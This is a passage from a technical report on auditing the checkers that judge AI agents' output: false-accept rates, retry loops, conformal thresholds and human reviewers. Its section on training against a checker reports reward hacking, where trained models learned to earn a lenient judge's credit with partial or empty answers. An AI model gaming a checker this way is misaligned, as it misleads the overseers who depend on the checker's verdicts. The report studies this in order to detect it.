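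The same arithmetic can estimate the base rate from the checker's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, which in this report's terms is:

> share of claims that are true = (share accepted − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − false-accept rate)

For the fairly good writer, this is (0.875 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.90, which is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge accepted 85% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the denominator would be 0.05, and a one-percentage-point error in the share accepted would move the estimate by 20 points.

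### Sampling what the checker accepts

People tend to notice false alarms because someone has to deal with each rejection. False accepts can go unnoticed, so a developer should regularly draw a random sample of accepted claims and have a person check them against the evidence without seeing the checker's reasoning.

A low rejection rate is no substitute for measuring the checker. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It reported no defects in one set of conversations, but that result gave no information about the real number.

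Small samples can mislead too. If 20 of 875 accepted claims are false, a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them on average, but there is about a 9% chance that it contains none. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *k* claims contains no false ones, the error rate is below about 3/*k* with 95% confidence. A developer therefore needs a sample of about 300 with no false claims to show that the rate is below 1%.

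Informal observation can also find errors that automated checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose 4,286 tests mostly kept passing while the system failed. A person who spent 30 minutes a week looking at the output from a user's perspective found more of these silent failures than the automated checks did.

### Why planted errors can be easier to catch

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a checker that decides whether to show or withhold answers that a model has drawn from a database. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. The checker withheld every answer with a planted error that its fixed rules covered, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist, and 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors that its judge had to recognise. But it withheld only 43.7%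 of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. The model had answered 72.9% of the questions correctly, and these rates imply that about 75% of the answers shown were correct. A developer who saw only the results for planted errors would have expected a far larger improvement.

Part of the reason is that people plant the errors they have thought of, and they have usually built the checker to catch the same ones. A model's own mistake can also look right at every step. In an example from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query uses a real table, runs, and correctly counts the rows whose location column names that state. It returns 2, but the right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago.

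The gap is sometimes smaller. A judge of clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) scored 0.939 on errors that researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors that physicians curated. Subtlety also matters, since most systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) caught more blatant errors than subtle ones. The best test set therefore includes real errors from the developer's own pipeline, which the regular samples of accepted claims will supply.

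### Measuring again after a change of model

A checker's false-accept rate depends partly on which model writes the claims. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared programs by 17 models on HumanEval, using its ordinary tests as the checker and a larger set of tests as ground truth. The ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct, so they fail on fewer inputs.

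Checkers that give a score have the same problem, but developers can adjust the passing score. When Iyengar used a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from a large Llama model than from a small one. The pattern disappeared after Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. A developer who replaces the writer agent's model should therefore repeat the audit instead of relying on the old error rates.

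### Retrying until something passes

Many pipelines send a rejected answer back and let the agent try again. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong.

Further attempts don't change that share. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, Iyengar's formula for the probability of delivering a right answer within *N* attempts is:

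> (*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

Here *a* is 0.09 and *s* is 0.18, so the probability can never exceed 0.09/0.18 = 50%.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 20 | 49% | 49% | 2% |

A better checker would help much more than extra attempts. If it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the answers it accepted would be right.

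In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this limit when many researchers hoped weak models could match strong ones by trying repeatedly. They generated many programs for each problem in two standard problem sets, used the ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried.

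This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests pass more of a strong model's wrong programs, because the two studies measured different things, although Iyengar describes that finding as a replication. Suppose a weak model writes 10% of its programs correctly and a strong one 90%, all the correct programs pass, and wrong ones pass at Iyengar's rates of 1.5% and 31%. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs would then be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though tests catch a smaller share of them.

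Retrying is riskier than the simple calculation suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. Easy ones pass early, so late passes come mostly from hard problems, where most attempts are wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people recheck mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The solutions were wrong 28% of the time on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. For the five-to-eight group, two language models acting as judges rated only 24% and 13% of the solutions wrong.

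Stroebl and colleagues also estimated how many attempts to allow. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts cost nothing. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero. The models are old, but the limit applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

A false accept is especially harmful in a retry loop because it ends the search, while a false alarm only delays it. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) therefore accepts a mathematical proof only if all 16 of its judgements are favourable. Requiring only 14 would have raised the false-accept rate from about 1% to 17%.

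### Training against a checker

Retrying selects answers that happen to get past the checker, while training can teach a model to produce them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A judge decided which checklist items each answer satisfied, and the model's reward depended on those decisions. Three stronger models then reviewed the items the judge had newly credited at each stage of training.

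With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge had often accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. With a stronger judge, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain.

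Results from other experiments differ on how serious this is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes some research in which training tolerates a checker's false accepts and some in which training amplifies them. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, some training runs worked well despite random errors, but systematic false accepts are dangerous if the model can discover what triggers them. In one experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned that the judge accepted empty answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an imperfect judge did no harm because its errors did not change the ranking of answers, but the model exploited checkers that were systematically too lenient.

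Developers should keep a second checker, or a set of claims that people have labelled, out of the training process. If the training checker's approval rate rises and the second measure doesn't, the model is probably learning to satisfy the checker. A developer who keeps rewriting an agent's instructions until more of its output passes can cause the same problem without any training.

### Conformal guarantees

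Conformal methods choose a checker's threshold so that the error rate has a known limit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a version that filters claims. With 99 test questions and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. An agent answers the 99 questions. A program splits the answers into claims, the checker gives each claim a score, and someone labels each claim true or false.
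2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. If the highest-scoring false claim scored 0.7, the threshold is 0.7.
3. The program sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. With *n* questions and an allowed error rate of α, it takes number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. When the agent answers a new question, the pipeline keeps only the claims that score above this threshold.

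If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. So there is at least a 90% chance that its threshold is no higher than the chosen one, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so answers about pump sales could nearly always be free of errors while answers about lawsuits often contain them. It also doesn't cover usefulness. An answer with no claims left counts as free of errors, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty answers. The guarantee also requires that the labels are right and that the test questions resemble the real ones. It didn't hold reliably when the questions changed or the claims included misleading distractors.

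Changing even a technical setting can make a threshold unreliable. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested a related method, which returns a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They kept the questions and the eight small models the same, but varied the models' numerical precision and temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. In one comparison, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to choose the threshold, but 63.9% on average, and 50.8% in the worst case, when they differed. Other combinations of settings caused much smaller drops, so a developer can't predict the drop without measuring it.

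### How well people catch plausible errors

The final checker is often a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. People accept false claims too, especially when nothing looks wrong.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions had warned that these checks were incomplete, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors. In 79% of the cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

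People were more careful after seeing the agent fail, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but a reviewer who sees mostly good output could easily become less careful in the same way.

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably encouraged trust.

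Other medical studies are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed the one fabrication found in 50 AI drafts. Cardiologists in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* identified most of a model's hallucinations. Missing information is harder to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians without the source document caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

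Review also takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Faster review isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors sooner and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. Developers can audit human reviewers too, by planting known errors in the material they review and counting how many they miss.

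### Choosing what to do with a claim

If a check has already produced the right value, as when a script recomputes a percentage from the filing, the pipeline should correct the claim. Otherwise it can accept the claim, abstain by leaving it out, or send it to a person. The best choice depends on these quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the claim is false
- *L*, the cost of publishing it if it is false
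- *V*, the value lost by leaving it out if it is true
- *R*, the cost of a review
- *m*, the share of false claims that the reviewer misses

Accepting the claim has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *V*. Sending it to review has an expected cost of *R* + *p* × *m* × *L*, assuming the reviewer never rejects a true claim. The table uses the checker from the base-rate calculation, with 10% of claims false. A true claim is worth $50 (*V*), the review itself costs $10 (*R*), and the reviewer misses 30% of false claims (*m*).

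| Claim | Accept | Leave out | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted it; an error costs $100 | **$2** | $49 | $11 |
| Checker accepted it; an error costs $1,000 | $23 | $49 | **$17** |
| Checker rejected it; an error costs $1,000 | $640 | **$18** | $202 |

Sending the rejected claim to this reviewer is a poor choice because 64% of rejected claims are false and the reviewer misses many of them. If a reviewer opened the filing and missed only 1% of them, the cost would fall to about $16 and review would be the cheapest option.

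When a checker rejects a correct answer and nothing replaces it, the problem goes unsolved. When each software problem got only one attempt, one checker that Iyengar studied reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1% by rejecting correct solutions. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm the rejected wrong solutions would have done.

How well a system identifies its own doubtful answers also affects how much of its output people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's.

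Some output isn't worth the time it takes to review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models review as a search in which finding an error takes five minutes on average. If fixing an error takes 10 minutes before publication and dealing with it afterwards takes 600, checking takes more time than it saves, on average, when fewer than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below this threshold, a developer would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

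Underestimating the error rate lets more errors through. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when they gave the true rate. As a result, 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none under the true rate.
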